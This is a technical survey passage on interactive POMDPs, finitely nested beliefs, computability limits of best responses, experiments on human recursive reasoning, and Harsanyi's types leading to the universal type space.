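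Agents that do not model anyone, which $i$ may reach at the bottom of its chain of beliefs about beliefs, pose a more serious difficulty. Such an agent cannot reason about why somebody sent a message, so an ordinary POMDP update would ignore it. Kakarlapudi, Anil and colleagues explain in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Communication in Open Multiagent Systems* why no agent would then send messages. An agent that thinks its listener ignores messages has no reason to send one, since sending one lowers its reward. An agent that models this agent therefore expects no messages from it, and the same reasoning repeats at each higher level.

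Gmytrasiewicz's solution is a "literal listener", which mixes the message into its belief without using Bayes' rule. If the message gives probability $m$ that the tiger is on the left, the listener's belief $b$ becomes $(1-w)b + wm$ for some weight $w$. With $w = 0.5$, a listener with belief 0.6 that receives the message 0.2 moves to 0.4. If it receives the same message again, it moves to 0.3, although it has learned nothing new. In the tiger example he sets $w$ to 1, so the listener adopts whatever number it receives. A speaker who knows this can set the listener's belief to any value, which is very close to what the non-manipulability assumption was meant to exclude.

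Kakarlapudi and colleagues avoid this by letting the message change only what the listener expects the speaker to do. Their agents fight wildfires and sometimes have to leave to refill their tanks. If a neighbour reports that it is out of suppressant, the listener predicts that it will not be fighting the fire, and uses that prediction instead of a fixed guess in the ordinary Bayesian update. In several of their simulated settings, agents that could communicate earned significantly higher rewards, and they sent fewer messages when the penalty for sending them was higher.

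*Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs* (Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz, 2023) keeps the literal listener but has it learn how informative messages are by counting how often it has received each message in each state. Ross and colleagues' agent similarly counted growls to learn how accurately it hears.

They illustrate the idea with a simpler listener that thinks it equally likely that the messages are always right, always wrong, or right half the time. Its hearing is 85% accurate, and it receives an observation and a message that both point to the same state. Its belief in that state rises from 0.5 to 0.85, the same as it would without the message, because it has no reason yet to trust the messages. But its probability that the messages are always right rises from one third to 0.57. If the state were then reset at random, the next message alone would raise its belief in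 the state that message names from 0.5 to 0.73.

In simulations of the tiger game, the counting listener's estimates came close to the true message frequencies after 30 steps. In another test, the listener received the same message at every step and became more certain about the tiger than an agent that received no messages. This test measured the listener's confidence more than its accuracy. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz warn that a more sophisticated speaker might exploit such a listener by telling the truth until the listener trusts it and then lying.

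## Beliefs about beliefs, cut off at a finite level

Agent $i$'s type contains beliefs about $j$'s type, which contains beliefs about $i$'s type, and the definition of a type does not end this chain. Gmytrasiewicz needed the literal listener because an agent's reasoning about other agents has to stop somewhere.

Suppose both agents in the tiger game are 96% sure that the tiger is on the left, each knows this about the other, and both have two decisions left. Opening the right-hand door now and listening afterwards is worth 4.6 to $i$, whatever $j$ does. Listening first is worth 6.4 if $j$ also listens, but −2 if $j$ opens a door, which resets the tiger's position. So $i$ should listen if it expects $j$ to listen, and open the right-hand door if it expects $j$ to open a door. Agent $j$ faces the same choice. To predict $j$, $i$ has to know what $j$ expects $i$ to do, which depends on what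 $j$ thinks $i$ expects $j$ to do, and so on.

### Why endless nesting defeats computation

A computable model of an agent is a programme, which is a finite string of symbols. All such strings can be listed from the shortest up, so there are only countably many computable models. There are uncountably many types, because even in the single-agent tiger game a type includes a probability that can be any real number between 0 and 1. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi conclude that many types are not computable models. Strategies also outnumber programmes. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give the example of an agent with two actions and no observations. Its deterministic strategies are the infinite sequences of zeros and ones, and programmes can produce almost none of them.

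Counting alone would not stop an agent from planning. A lone agent can round its belief to six decimal places and misjudge the expected reward of opening a door by about 0.0001 at most. Endless nesting is worse, because the type then contains endlessly many beliefs, and a very deep one can decide the action. If the chain in the example above ended fifty layers down with an agent who opens a door, everyone above that agent should open one too. (Some endless chains do have short descriptions, such as "both agents listen, both expect this, both expect the other to expect it, and so on".)

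The nesting also makes each belief update an endless calculation. To update its belief once, $i$ needs the probabilities of $j$'s actions, so it has to solve $j$'s planning problem, which requires solving $i$'s, and so on. A programme can only cut this chain off at greater and greater depths, and the answers may converge. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore describe the belief update and the optimal actions as only asymptotically computable. Wyeth and colleagues define a closely related idea: a function is *limit-computable* if a programme's successive outputs approach its value, even if nobody can tell how close the current output is.

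Cutting off the chain of beliefs at a deeper level need not make the optimal action settle. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates recursive reasoning with Sally and Anne, who play rock-paper-scissors. If Anne expects Sally to repeat her last move, paper, Anne should play scissors. If Sally foresees this, she should play rock. With one more step Anne should play paper, and with another Sally should play scissors. The moves keep cycling however many steps one adds.

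### Building types from the bottom

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi avoid the regress by building beliefs up from level 0. An agent's level-0 belief is a probability distribution over physical states only, and a level-0 type is such a belief together with a frame. A level-0 type is therefore an ordinary POMDP, in which the other agent appears only as noise in the transition, observation and reward functions. In the tiger game, a level-0 agent $j$ might assume that something opens each door with probability 0.1 at every step. It still hears the creaks, but they do not change its belief about the tiger, because in its model they are unrelated to the tiger's position.

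The level-0 models of $j$ are its level-0 types plus the subintentional models. A level-1 belief of $i$ is a distribution over physical states and level-0 models of $j$. Higher levels follow the same pattern, and in general

$$IS_{i,0} = S, \qquad IS_{i,l} = S \times M_{j,l-1},$$

where $M_{j,l-1}$ contains all the subintentional models of $j$ and all its types up to level $l-1$. The number $l$ is the agent's *strategy level*. The belief update and the definition of $OPT(\theta_i)$ are the same as before, but now the recursion ends when it reaches a level-0 type or a subintentional model.

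In the earlier examples where $j$ plays as if it were alone, $i$ is a level-1 agent. A level-2 agent can also consider that $j$ might listen for creaks and try to work out what $i$ is doing. Because $M_{j,l-1}$ includes the lower levels, a level-3 agent can be unsure whether $j$ is at level 0, 1 or 2, and can learn $j$'s level from its observations.

### What carries over, and the cost

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that value iteration converges to a unique solution for every finitely nested I-POMDP, whatever values it starts from. The bound on the number of rounds is the same as for a POMDP and does not depend on the strategy level or the number of models. The 88 rounds that were enough for the single-agent tiger game with a discount factor of 0.9 are therefore enough at any level.

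The proof carries over because $i$ obtains the probabilities of $j$'s actions from the lower levels before solving its own problem. Those probabilities are then fixed, so $i$ effectively faces a POMDP with more states. If the nesting of beliefs never ended, they would depend on the values that $i$ was trying to compute.

The value function also remains piecewise linear and convex, for the same reason as in a POMDP. But a plan's alpha vector now has one entry for each interactive state, so with two tiger positions and ten models of $j$ it has 20 entries.

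Both results assume exact solutions at lower levels, where small errors can matter. When a lone $j$ has two decisions left and is 99% sure where the tiger is, listening and opening a door have equal value, so $i$ should give each action probability one half. If a rounding error breaks the tie, $i$ will predict one action with certainty.

The main difficulty is the number of problems to solve. If there are at most $M$ models at each level, a level-$l$ agent has to solve $M$ problems of level $l-1$, each of which requires solving $M$ problems of level $l-2$, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give the total as $O(M^l)$ POMDPs. With ten models at each level, an agent has to solve 11 problems at level 1, 111 at level 2 and 1,111 at level 3, including its own. This assumes that every model of $j$ contains a separate set of models of $i$. If they all share one set, $i$ can solve each problem once,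 and a level-3 agent has to solve only 31.

The number of models also tends to grow during play, since $i$ doesn't know what $j$ hears. An agent $j$ that pays attention to creaks can receive six different observations, so after three steps one model of it may have become as many as 216. Solving even one finitely nested I-POMDP is hard. Like POMDPs, they are PSPACE-hard for finite horizons and undecidable for infinite ones.

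### What the cut-off assumes

A level-$l$ agent cannot represent an opponent whose strategy level is $l$ or higher. Its interactive states include no model of such an opponent, so no observation can make it believe it faces one. Suppose Anne has level 1 and thinks Sally favours her own recent moves. If Sally has level 2, she can predict Anne's move and beat it every time. Anne will keep revising her estimate of Sally's habits, because a change of habit is the only explanation available in her model.

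The level-0 assumption matters as much as the number of levels. Suppose the two agents who are 96% sure the tiger is on the left are each certain that the other reasons exactly one level below itself. If a level-0 agent ignores the other completely, it listens, because it expects 6.4 from listening and 4.6 from opening the door. A level-1 agent therefore expects the other to listen and listens too, and so does an agent at any higher level.

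Suppose instead that the level-0 agent assumes something opens each door with probability 0.1. Listening is then worth only about 4.2 to it, so it opens the door. A level-1 agent expects this, which makes listening worth −2, so it also opens the door, as does every higher-level agent. This small change to the level-0 assumption reverses the decision at every level, however many are added.

Researchers can sometimes test the level-0 rule. Buergi and colleagues compared four accounts of what people expect a non-strategic opponent to do in rock-paper-scissors. These were based on the frequency of past actions, the rewards players had received, both received and missed rewards, or a mixture of frequencies and rewards. The pooled data favoured action frequencies with near certainty. The evidence was weaker in individual data sets with human opponents, where the probability that this was the most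 common rule ranged from 0.49 to 0.81. These results support a level-0 rule based on action frequencies for one family of games, and a modeller would have to repeat the test for others.

### Why no computable agent is optimal against all others

Adding levels cannot fully solve the problem of more sophisticated opponents. For any computable agent A that plays matching pennies repeatedly and wins when the coins match, someone can write a program B that runs a copy of A on the history so far, finds A's next move and plays the opposite, so A loses every round. Another agent could run a copy of B in the same way and win every round, so A is not optimal against B. No computable agent is therefore optimal against all computable opponents. Randomising does not make A optimal either, because B can compute A's probabilities and choose the side that A is less likely to play, which leaves A winning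 at most half the time.

To do better against B, A would have to model B's model of A, and so simulate itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this obstacle to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

In matching pennies, every computable opponent has a computable best response, even though no agent plays the best response to all of them. Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved the stronger result that in a large class of games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

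Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, explain the main ingredient. Suppose all programmes are numbered and each is run with its own number as input. Some stop with output 0, some stop with a different output, and some never stop. No programme that always halts can correctly separate the numbers of the first group from those of the second, even if it may classify the remaining numbers either way.

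In outline, a strategy can use this fact by treating the opponent's moves in certain rounds as answers, with cooperation meaning "0" and defection meaning "something else". It simulates the programmes for more and more steps as the game goes on. If a simulation shows that an answer was wrong, the strategy punishes the opponent from then on. An opponent that always answered correctly would avoid punishment, but every computable opponent eventually gives a wrong answer.

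Dargaj and Simonsen proved that, for long-run average payoffs, a game allows computable strategies with no computable best response exactly when a player's best possible payoff depends on what the other player does. Rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies do not meet this condition, because every move has a winning reply, and a player can run the opponent's programme to predict the move and play that reply.

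It is less clear how much these limits matter for agents that settle for nearly optimal play. Dargaj and Simonsen cite a result by Fortnow and Whang that, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a strategy that runs in polynomial time can prevent every computable opponent from becoming even approximately optimal. That result is about long-run averages. With discounting, distant rewards hardly matter, so a player that knows the opponent's programme can get as close to the optimum as it likes by searching all its own sequences of moves up to some finite horizon. But an agent usually doesn't know the programme. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi think that work on learning in repeated games strongly suggests that approximate optimality is achievable, though they leave open whether that work applies to I-POMDPs.

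### How many levels people use

Several experiments have tried to measure how deeply people reason about others. Doshi, Qu and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling Human Recursive Reasoning*, fitted simplified I-POMDPs to people's choices in two-player games where the players take turns. When both players could gain, participants showed first-level or second-level reasoning, more often the first. In a simpler game where one player's gain was the other's loss, most participants attributed first-level reasoning to their opponents and so reasoned at the second level themselves.

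*Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games* (Qu, Doshi and Goodie, 2012) extended the model to longer games that call for a third level of reasoning. Participants believed they were playing other people, but the researchers had programmed the opponents to reason at level 0, 1 or 2. Goodie, a psychologist, said in a University of Georgia account of the original experiment that people reason this deeply "fairly easily and automatically" if the game is simple and competitive.

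Unlike Bayesian-rational agents, participants in the fitted model are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one, and they learn less from evidence than Bayes' rule prescribes. The model represents this slower learning by raising the probability of each observation to a power $\gamma$ (not a discount factor here), where a value of 1 gives Bayes' rule. For participants who faced level-0 opponents, one version of the model had an estimated $\gamma$ of 0.16. If an opponent's move was four times as likely under one model of the opponent as under another, an initially undecided Bayesian would become 80% sure of the better model, while a participant with $\gamma = 0.16$ would become only 56% sure.

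Qu and colleagues tested the models on data they had not used to fit these parameters. When participants faced level-2 opponents, the I-POMDP models predicted scores for participants' choices with a mean squared error of about 0.0009, compared with 0.0082 for a version of fictitious play and 0.45 for random choice. When participants faced level-0 opponents, the I-POMDP models had a much smaller advantage over random choice, with errors of 0.0014 or 0.0025 compared with 0.0041, and fictitious play did worse than random choice. The results are good evidence that people's choices in these games fit third-level reasoning, but they do not establish that people carry out the calculation. Doshi and colleagues explicitly make no such claim for their own models.

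A game with more room for cooperation produced lower estimates. *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought* (Xiang, Ray and colleagues, 2012) analysed 195 pairs who played a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor received $20 and chose how much to send to a partner. The amount sent was tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers inferred each investor's level of reasoning and aversion to earning more than the partner.

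They classified 102 investors as level 0, 49 as level 1 and 44 as level 2. Investors at levels 1 and 2 earned significantly more than those at level 0, but levels 1 and 2 did not differ significantly from each other. The model fitted significantly better than chance, though by a modest margin. It assigned a typical probability of about 0.30 to the action an investor took in a round, compared with 0.20 for a random choice among the model's five actions. The distribution of levels also differed according to whether an investor's partner had a psychiatric diagnosis, so an estimated level may reflect the partner as well as the investor's ability.

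Buergi and colleagues found deeper reasoning in a study of 553 people who played variants of rock-paper-scissors. In some of the experiments, participants faced artificial opponents that stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds, without knowing whether or when the opponent changed. On average, participants scored above chance against all three levels, but scores fell as the opponent's level rose. About 78% correctly inferred their opponents' level. The estimated maximum level was 3 for 79% of participants. Since no artificial opponent went above level 2, reasoning beyond level 3 could not raise scores in these rounds, and the experiment could not show whether people were capable of it.

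These studies define "level" somewhat differently. In the trust game, even a level-0 investor plans ahead and updates a belief about how fair the partner is, while a level-0 player of rock-paper-scissors only favours recent moves. The 52% at level 0 in one game and the 79% with a maximum of 3 in the other are therefore not directly comparable. Some apparent strategic reasoning may also have a simpler explanation. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* found that many children and adults seemed to reason about their opponent's thinking in matching pennies, but that a rule based only on the previous round often described their play better.

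Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, gave a machine a second-order model of a person and tested whether this helped the person. Participants taught the machine, a virtual learner, a rule for sorting cards into two bins, and the learner responded to each card with a statement about the rule. The learner's interactive states paired a possible rule with a model of the teacher, including what the teacher thought the learner knew. This model allowed for two common biases in the teacher's reasoning. When the learner detected a misunderstanding, it told the teacher which rule it believed was intended and which alternative it had not yet ruled out.

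The researchers recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, each of whom taught three learners. One was the second-order learner, and the other two had beliefs only about the rule. To make the comparison fairer, these two could also make two statements at once, either when the second-order model would have done so or at random times. After double statements, participants chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the others ($p < 0.003$ in both comparisons). They also rated its feedback as more useful (3.62, against 3.14 for each of the others), but they were not significantly more confident in it, and many could not tell the learners apart.

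A first-order learner would have added nothing in this task, since the teacher always knows the rule and the learner has no doubt about that. How much an extra level helps thus depends on what the other agent might be wrong about. Callaghan and colleagues also avoided solving the planning problem, the part of an I-POMDP that takes the most computation. They used the framework only to track beliefs and chose the learner's statements by a separate rule.

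### A computable recursive theory of mind

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, propose a way to keep the planning but do it with less computation. All their agents see the physical state, so they are uncertain only about how the others behave. A level-0 agent acts at random or follows a simple rule. In one version of the framework, an agent at level $k+1$ assumes that everyone else is at level $k$ and plays a best response. Since the state is visible and the others' behaviour is fixed, the agent can find that response by solving an ordinary Markov decision process, which is far easier than solving a POMDP.

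In the other version, an agent at level $k+1$ thinks that the others may have any level from 0 to $k$. The probabilities come from a Poisson distribution, cut off at $k$ and rescaled to add up to 1. Its parameter $\lambda$ is the average level in the population. The agent is uncertain about $\lambda$ and starts with a Gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, whose mean is $a/b$. After $m$ rounds in which an opponent plays at levels $k_1, \dots, k_m$, its new estimate is

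$$\lambda' = \frac{a + \sum_r k_r}{b + m}.$$

With $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the agent initially expects an average level of 1.5. If the opponent then plays at levels 0, 1 and 1, the estimate falls to $5/5 = 1$. A level-3 agent would now assign probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the opponent being at levels 0, 1 and 2.

An exact best response to this mixture would again require solving a POMDP, because the opponent's level is hidden. Zhu and colleagues instead use an approximation that solves one Markov decision process for each possible level and averages each action's values using the agent's probabilities for the levels. The agent then chooses the action with the highest average. This amounts to planning as if the agent would know the opponent's level from the next step onwards, so it never takes an action to find out that level.

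The number of decision processes grows in proportion to the agent's level, instead of as $M^l$, because there is only one model per level. In the version with a mixture of levels, the agent has to solve them again whenever its estimate of $\lambda$ changes. The framework takes less computation than an I-POMDP but leaves out much of what an I-POMDP type contains. The other agents have no private beliefs about the physical world, and their strategies depend only on the current state.

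The update also assumes that the agent observes the opponent's level in each round, a strong assumption because one action can fit several levels. In the example with Sally and Anne, Sally plays paper at both level 0 and level 6. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the belief may never settle, and they leave experiments to future work.

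## Harsanyi's types and the space of all belief hierarchies

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut off the chain of beliefs about beliefs so that an agent can compute with it. In the 1960s, Harsanyi kept the whole chain, in a form that spares the modeller from writing out the levels. His *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) studies games of *incomplete information*, in which players do not know all the rules. A player may not know what payoffs or strategies another player has, or how much that player knows.

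Poker players have *imperfect* information because they cannot see one another's hands, but their information is not *incomplete*, because they know the rules and the odds of every deal. Harsanyi proposed replacing a game of incomplete information with an equivalent game of imperfect information, whose rules and odds the players know.

### The regress of expectations

In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. As with the two agents and the tiger, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Harsanyi calls firm 1's expectation about firm 2's costs a first-order expectation. Firm 1's expectation about firm 2's first-order expectation is a second-order expectation, and so on without end.

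If the firms express their expectations as probabilities, a first-order expectation is a distribution over payoff functions, a second-order expectation is a distribution over such distributions, and so on. The number of expectations also grows with the number of firms. With five firms, each must form 4 first-order expectations, 16 second-order ones and 64 third-order ones. Harsanyi accepted that mathematicians could define these distributions properly, but he expected any model built from them to be "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

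### Reducing all ignorance to ignorance of payoffs

Harsanyi lists three basic things that players may not know: what outcome a combination of strategies produces, how much a player values an outcome, and which strategies a player has. Not knowing either of the first two means not knowing the payoffs, because a payoff function gives the value a player puts on the outcome of each combination of strategies.

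He also reduces the third to ignorance of payoffs. If Ann does not know whether Bob can use a certain strategy, she can suppose that he always can, but that it gives him an extremely low payoff, whatever anyone else does, when it is really unavailable. A rational Bob then never chooses it in that case, so Ann's predictions stay the same. In Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's example of two robotic vehicles, trees may hide the better observation point from the second vehicle, which then does not have the option of going there. Harsanyi's method keeps the option but gives it a payoff of, say, −1,000 when trees hide the point.

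The same method covers ignorance about what another player knows. Suppose Ann doesn't know whether Bob can hear the tiger. If he can, his strategies include "open the right-hand door after a growl from the left, and the left-hand door otherwise". If he is deaf, he cannot make his action depend on the growl. Ann's doubt about his hearing is therefore a doubt about which strategies he has, and it can be represented by giving the strategies that depend on the growl a very low payoff if he is deaf. After these reductions, all the players know one another's strategies, and only the payoff functions remain uncertain.

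### The attribute vector

Harsanyi then gives each player $i$ an *attribute vector* $c_i = (a_i, b_i)$. Here $a_i$ contains what player $i$ knows about its own and other players' payoff functions beyond what everyone knows, and $b_i$ contains the parameters of $i$'s subjective probabilities that some other player does not know.

Suppose Ann and Bob share a staircase with a broken lamp. A working lamp is worth 1 to each. Either can pay for the repair, which costs that person 0.1 or 0.6, and if both pay, both bear their costs. Each knows only their own cost. Ann's cost is her $a_i$, and her $b_i$ determines the probability she assigns to each of Bob's possible attribute vectors.

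Ann's probabilities cover Bob's whole vector, including his beliefs, so we don't need to write out the regress. Her vector determines her probabilities for his vector, and each of his possible vectors determines his probabilities for hers. We can compute her third-order expectation from these. Harsanyi writes the players' probabilities as $R_i(c^i \mid c_i)$, where $c^i$ is the vectors of everyone except $i$, and their payoffs as $V_i(s_1, \dots, s_n; c_1, \dots, c_n)$, where the $s_i$ are strategies. Everyone knows the functions $R_i$ and $V_i$, and the uncertainty is only about the vectors.

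Some facts may be unknown to everybody, such as whether the landlord will repair the lamp anyway. Harsanyi removes these facts by averaging each player's payoff over them, using that player's own probabilities. If Ann gives the landlord's repair a probability of 0.3, paying for a repair herself adds at most 0.7 to her expected benefit. Her payoff function therefore depends on her beliefs as well as her costs and tastes.

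Each possible value of the vector $c_i$ is a possible *type* of player $i$, who knows its own type but generally not the others'. The vector includes the player's belief, which a frame leaves out.

So far, Harsanyi analyses the game as some player $j$ sees it, and $j$ believes that everyone knows the functions $V_i$ and $R_i$. Ann might assume that Bob's cost is either 0.1 or 0.6 when it is really 0.3, and Bob would then be analysing a different game. Her model still determines her own choice, because she acts on what she assumes, but it may fail to predict Bob's.

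### Adding a common prior

The next step requires consistency between the players' beliefs. Suppose that nature draws all the vectors from one probability distribution $R^*$, which everyone knows, and that each player then sees only its own vector. The result is a game of complete but imperfect information, like poker. Harsanyi calls it a *Bayesian game*, and game theorists now call $R^*$ a *common prior*. It can stand in for the original game if

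$$R_i(c^i \mid c_i) = R^*(c^i \mid c_i)$$

for every player and every type, so that each type assigns the same probabilities in both games. Harsanyi then calls the two games *Bayes-equivalent* for player $j$. He postulates that $j$ should play them in the same way, since a Bayesian uses subjective probabilities exactly as it would use known objective ones.

In the lamp game, a common prior might look like this:

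| | Bob's cost is 0.1 | Bob's cost is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's cost is 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ann's cost is 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If Ann finds that her cost is 0.1, she assigns probability $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ to Bob's cost also being 0.1. If her cost is 0.6, she assigns probability 0.2 to Bob's cost being 0.1.

Not every set of beliefs comes from such a table. Suppose Ann always thinks Bob's cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. Bob thinks the same about Ann's cost if his own is 0.1, but if his own is 0.6, he gives probability 0.8 to hers being 0.1. Ann's beliefs require the two entries in each row to be equal, and the low-cost Bob's beliefs require the two entries in the first column to be equal, so all four must be 0.25. The high-cost Bob would then have to give probability 0.5, not 0.8, to Ann's cost being 0.1. No common prior can therefore produce all these beliefs, although none of them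 is unreasonable by itself.

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by `Bayesian' Players, Part III*, Harsanyi (1968) shows that a common prior is essentially unique if it exists. He recommends looking for a consistent model unless there is a special reason not to, but he also extends the theory to inconsistent games.

The lottery is partly a fiction. Harsanyi suggests imagining that chance picks the players from populations of people with different attributes, as a rough picture of the social process that brought them together. An outside observer who knew only what the players have in common would see the situation this way. Reinhard Selten proposed treating every type as a separate player, so the lamp game would have four players: a low-cost and a high-cost Ann, and a low-cost and a high-cost Bob. After all four have chosen, a lottery selects one Ann and one Bob to receive payoffs.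 Selten's version adds fictitious players, but Ann no longer has to exist before she has a cost, and the approach works even when the players' beliefs are inconsistent.

### Bayesian Nash equilibrium

In a Bayesian game, a strategy assigns an action to each of a player's types. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every type's action is a best response to the other players' strategies, given that type's beliefs.

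Suppose first that the costs in the lamp game are independent, with all four entries at 0.25, and that each player pays only if their own cost is 0.1. A low-cost player expects 0.9 from paying and 0.5 from not paying, since the other player pays half the time. A high-cost player expects 0.4 from paying and 0.5 from not paying. Neither type gains by deviating, so this is an equilibrium.

With the correlated prior in the table, the same rule fails. A high-cost player now thinks the other has a low cost with probability only 0.2, so under that rule paying yields 0.4 and waiting yields 0.2. In one equilibrium, low-cost players always pay and high-cost players pay with probability 0.25. A high-cost player then expects the other to pay with probability $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$, and is indifferent between paying and waiting. A low-cost player expects $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.85$ from waiting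 and 0.9 from paying, and so pays. The costs and payoffs are the same under both priors, so behaviour changes only because the players' beliefs differ.

Under either prior there is another equilibrium, in which Ann always pays and Bob never does. As with Nash equilibrium, the players cannot tell from the definition alone which one to expect.

Ann could also choose her rule before learning her cost, by maximising her average payoff over both types. Harsanyi shows that this gives the same choices for every type, except possibly types with probability zero. Each type's payoff contributes separately to the average, so a better choice for any type with positive probability raises the average. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, he shows that the Nash equilibria of the Bayesian game correspond to the equilibria of the original game of incomplete information.

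### Unrolling types into belief hierarchies

Harsanyi's compact description is useful only if it can represent the beliefs that players may have. To check this, one can convert types back into explicit *belief hierarchies*. A player's hierarchy starts with first-order beliefs, which are about the facts. Second-order beliefs are about the facts together with the other player's first-order beliefs, and the hierarchy continues in this way without end.

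Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, illustrates the conversion with a type space in which Ann has types A and A′ and Bob has types B and B′. The example can be read as an auction in which each is unsure whether the other puts a high or low value on a painting. A type here contains only beliefs, and the values are specified separately.

| Type | Belief about the other's value and type | First-order belief | Second-order belief |
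|---|---|---|---|
| A | Certain: high, B | Bob's value is high | Bob's value is high, and he thinks Ann's equally likely to be high or low |
| A′ | 0.3: high, B′; 0.7: low, B′ | Bob's value is high with probability 0.3 | As at first order, and in both cases Bob is certain that Ann's value is low |
| B | 0.5: high, A′; 0.5: low, A | Ann's value is equally likely to be high or low | 0.5: Ann's value is high and she gives his a 0.3 chance of being high; 0.5: hers is low and she is certain his is high |
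| B′ | Certain: low, A′ | Ann's value is low | Ann's value is low, and she gives his a 0.3 chance of being high |

Ignoring the other player's type gives the first-order beliefs. Replacing that type with its first-order belief gives the second-order beliefs, and replacing it with its second-order belief gives the third-order beliefs. At third order, A′ is therefore certain that Bob is certain both that Ann's value is low and that she gives his value a 0.3 chance of being high. Type A is certain that Bob's value is high and that he is uncertain between the two possibilities in row B of the table. The procedure can continue to any order, although the whole type space takes up only four rows.

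The second-order belief is a joint belief about the facts and the other agent's beliefs, for the same reason that a belief in an I-POMDP covers pairs of a physical state and a model. For example, if the uncertain fact is Bob's action, we need Ann's joint belief to tell whether she thinks his action is a best response to what he expects, and so whether she believes he is rational.

No common prior can give type B positive probability. B thinks Ann is equally likely to be A or A′, so such a prior would have to give positive probability to the pair (A′, B), but A′ is certain that Bob is B′. Type A must also have zero prior probability, because A is certain that Bob is B. A type space can therefore describe beliefs that could not come from any common prior.

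Types may also differ only in their very high-order beliefs. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (Oyama, 2015) lists the types in the email game, where a fact is either $\theta_0$ or $\theta_1$. In the usual story, Ann learns the fact. If it is $\theta_1$, her computer sends a message to Bob's, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one is lost. Each message is lost with probability $\varepsilon$. A player's type is the number of messages that player's computer has sent.

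If Ann's computer has sent $n \ge 1$ messages, she gives probability $1/(2-\varepsilon)$ to her last message having been lost, so that Bob's computer has sent $n-1$. She gives the remaining probability to his computer having sent $n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these probabilities are about 0.53 and 0.47. After one message, Ann is certain of $\theta_1$ but thinks there is a 0.53 chance that Bob has heard nothing. After two, she is certain that he is certain of $\theta_1$. Ann's types 10 and 11 have the same beliefs up to the nineteenth order and differ at the twentieth, so cutting off the hierarchies at any fixed order would merge some of her types.

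### The space of all types

A small type space contains only the hierarchies the modeller happened to include. To find out whether types can represent all the others, one can build the set of all possible hierarchies directly. Let $S$ be the set of facts and write $\Delta(X)$ for the set of probability distributions over $X$. Then define

$$X_0 = S, \qquad X_k = X_{k-1} \times \Delta(X_{k-1}).$$

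A first-order belief is a member of $\Delta(X_0)$, a second-order belief is a member of $\Delta(X_1)$, and so on. If the only fact is whether the tiger is on the left, a first-order belief is a number between 0 and 1. A second-order belief is a probability distribution over pairs of a tiger position and such a number.

Most sequences of beliefs built this way are inconsistent. Ann's first-order belief might give the tiger a 0.3 chance of being on the left, while her second-order belief gives a total of 0.4 to the pairs with the tiger on the left. A hierarchy is *coherent* if each belief gives the same probabilities as the one below it to the events they both cover. Every hierarchy that comes from a type is coherent, because all its beliefs come from one distribution.

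In the other direction, one has to combine infinitely many beliefs into a single distribution. Kolmogorov's extension theorem, a standard result in probability, does this under suitable conditions. For example, if someone states probabilities for a coin's first toss, its first two tosses, its first three and so on, and these never conflict, then exactly one distribution over endless sequences of tosses agrees with them all. In the same way, a coherent hierarchy determines exactly one distribution over the facts and the other player's complete hierarchies.

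That distribution may still give some probability to hierarchies of the other player that are incoherent. Such a belief cannot occur in a type space, where every type is coherent. One therefore keeps only the hierarchies of players who are certain that the other is coherent, then those who are also certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. In the literature this condition has the name *common knowledge of coherence*, or more exactly common certainty, because it concerns probability 1 and not truth. If $T^*$ is the set of hierarchies that pass every round, then

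$$T^* \cong \Delta(S \times T^*).$$

The symbol $\cong$ stands for a one-to-one correspondence that is continuous in both directions. Each hierarchy in $T^*$ corresponds to exactly one belief about the facts and the other player's hierarchy, and vice versa. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved this in 1985 for compact sets of facts. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave the version above in 1993, assuming that $S$ is a complete separable metric space, such as a finite set or the real numbers.

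The set $T^*$ is the *universal type space*. Siniscalchi's four auction types correspond to four hierarchies in it, and every other type space with the same facts and regularity conditions also maps into it. Harsanyi's types can therefore represent all coherent beliefs in these settings. Types with the same hierarchy map to the same element of $T^*$, which matters for some solution concepts but not for others, such as interim correlated rationalizability.

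Whether a universal space exists depends on how a model represents beliefs. Siniscalchi reports that there is none for models in which players assign no probabilities and each knows only which of several groups of possible worlds contains the real one.

### What happens without topological assumptions

Compactness and metrics are topological assumptions, which give the set of facts a notion of closeness. Probability theory requires only a list of events that have probabilities. Heifetz and Samet (1999), in *Coherent beliefs are not always types*, construct a set of facts for which some coherent hierarchies do not correspond to any type.

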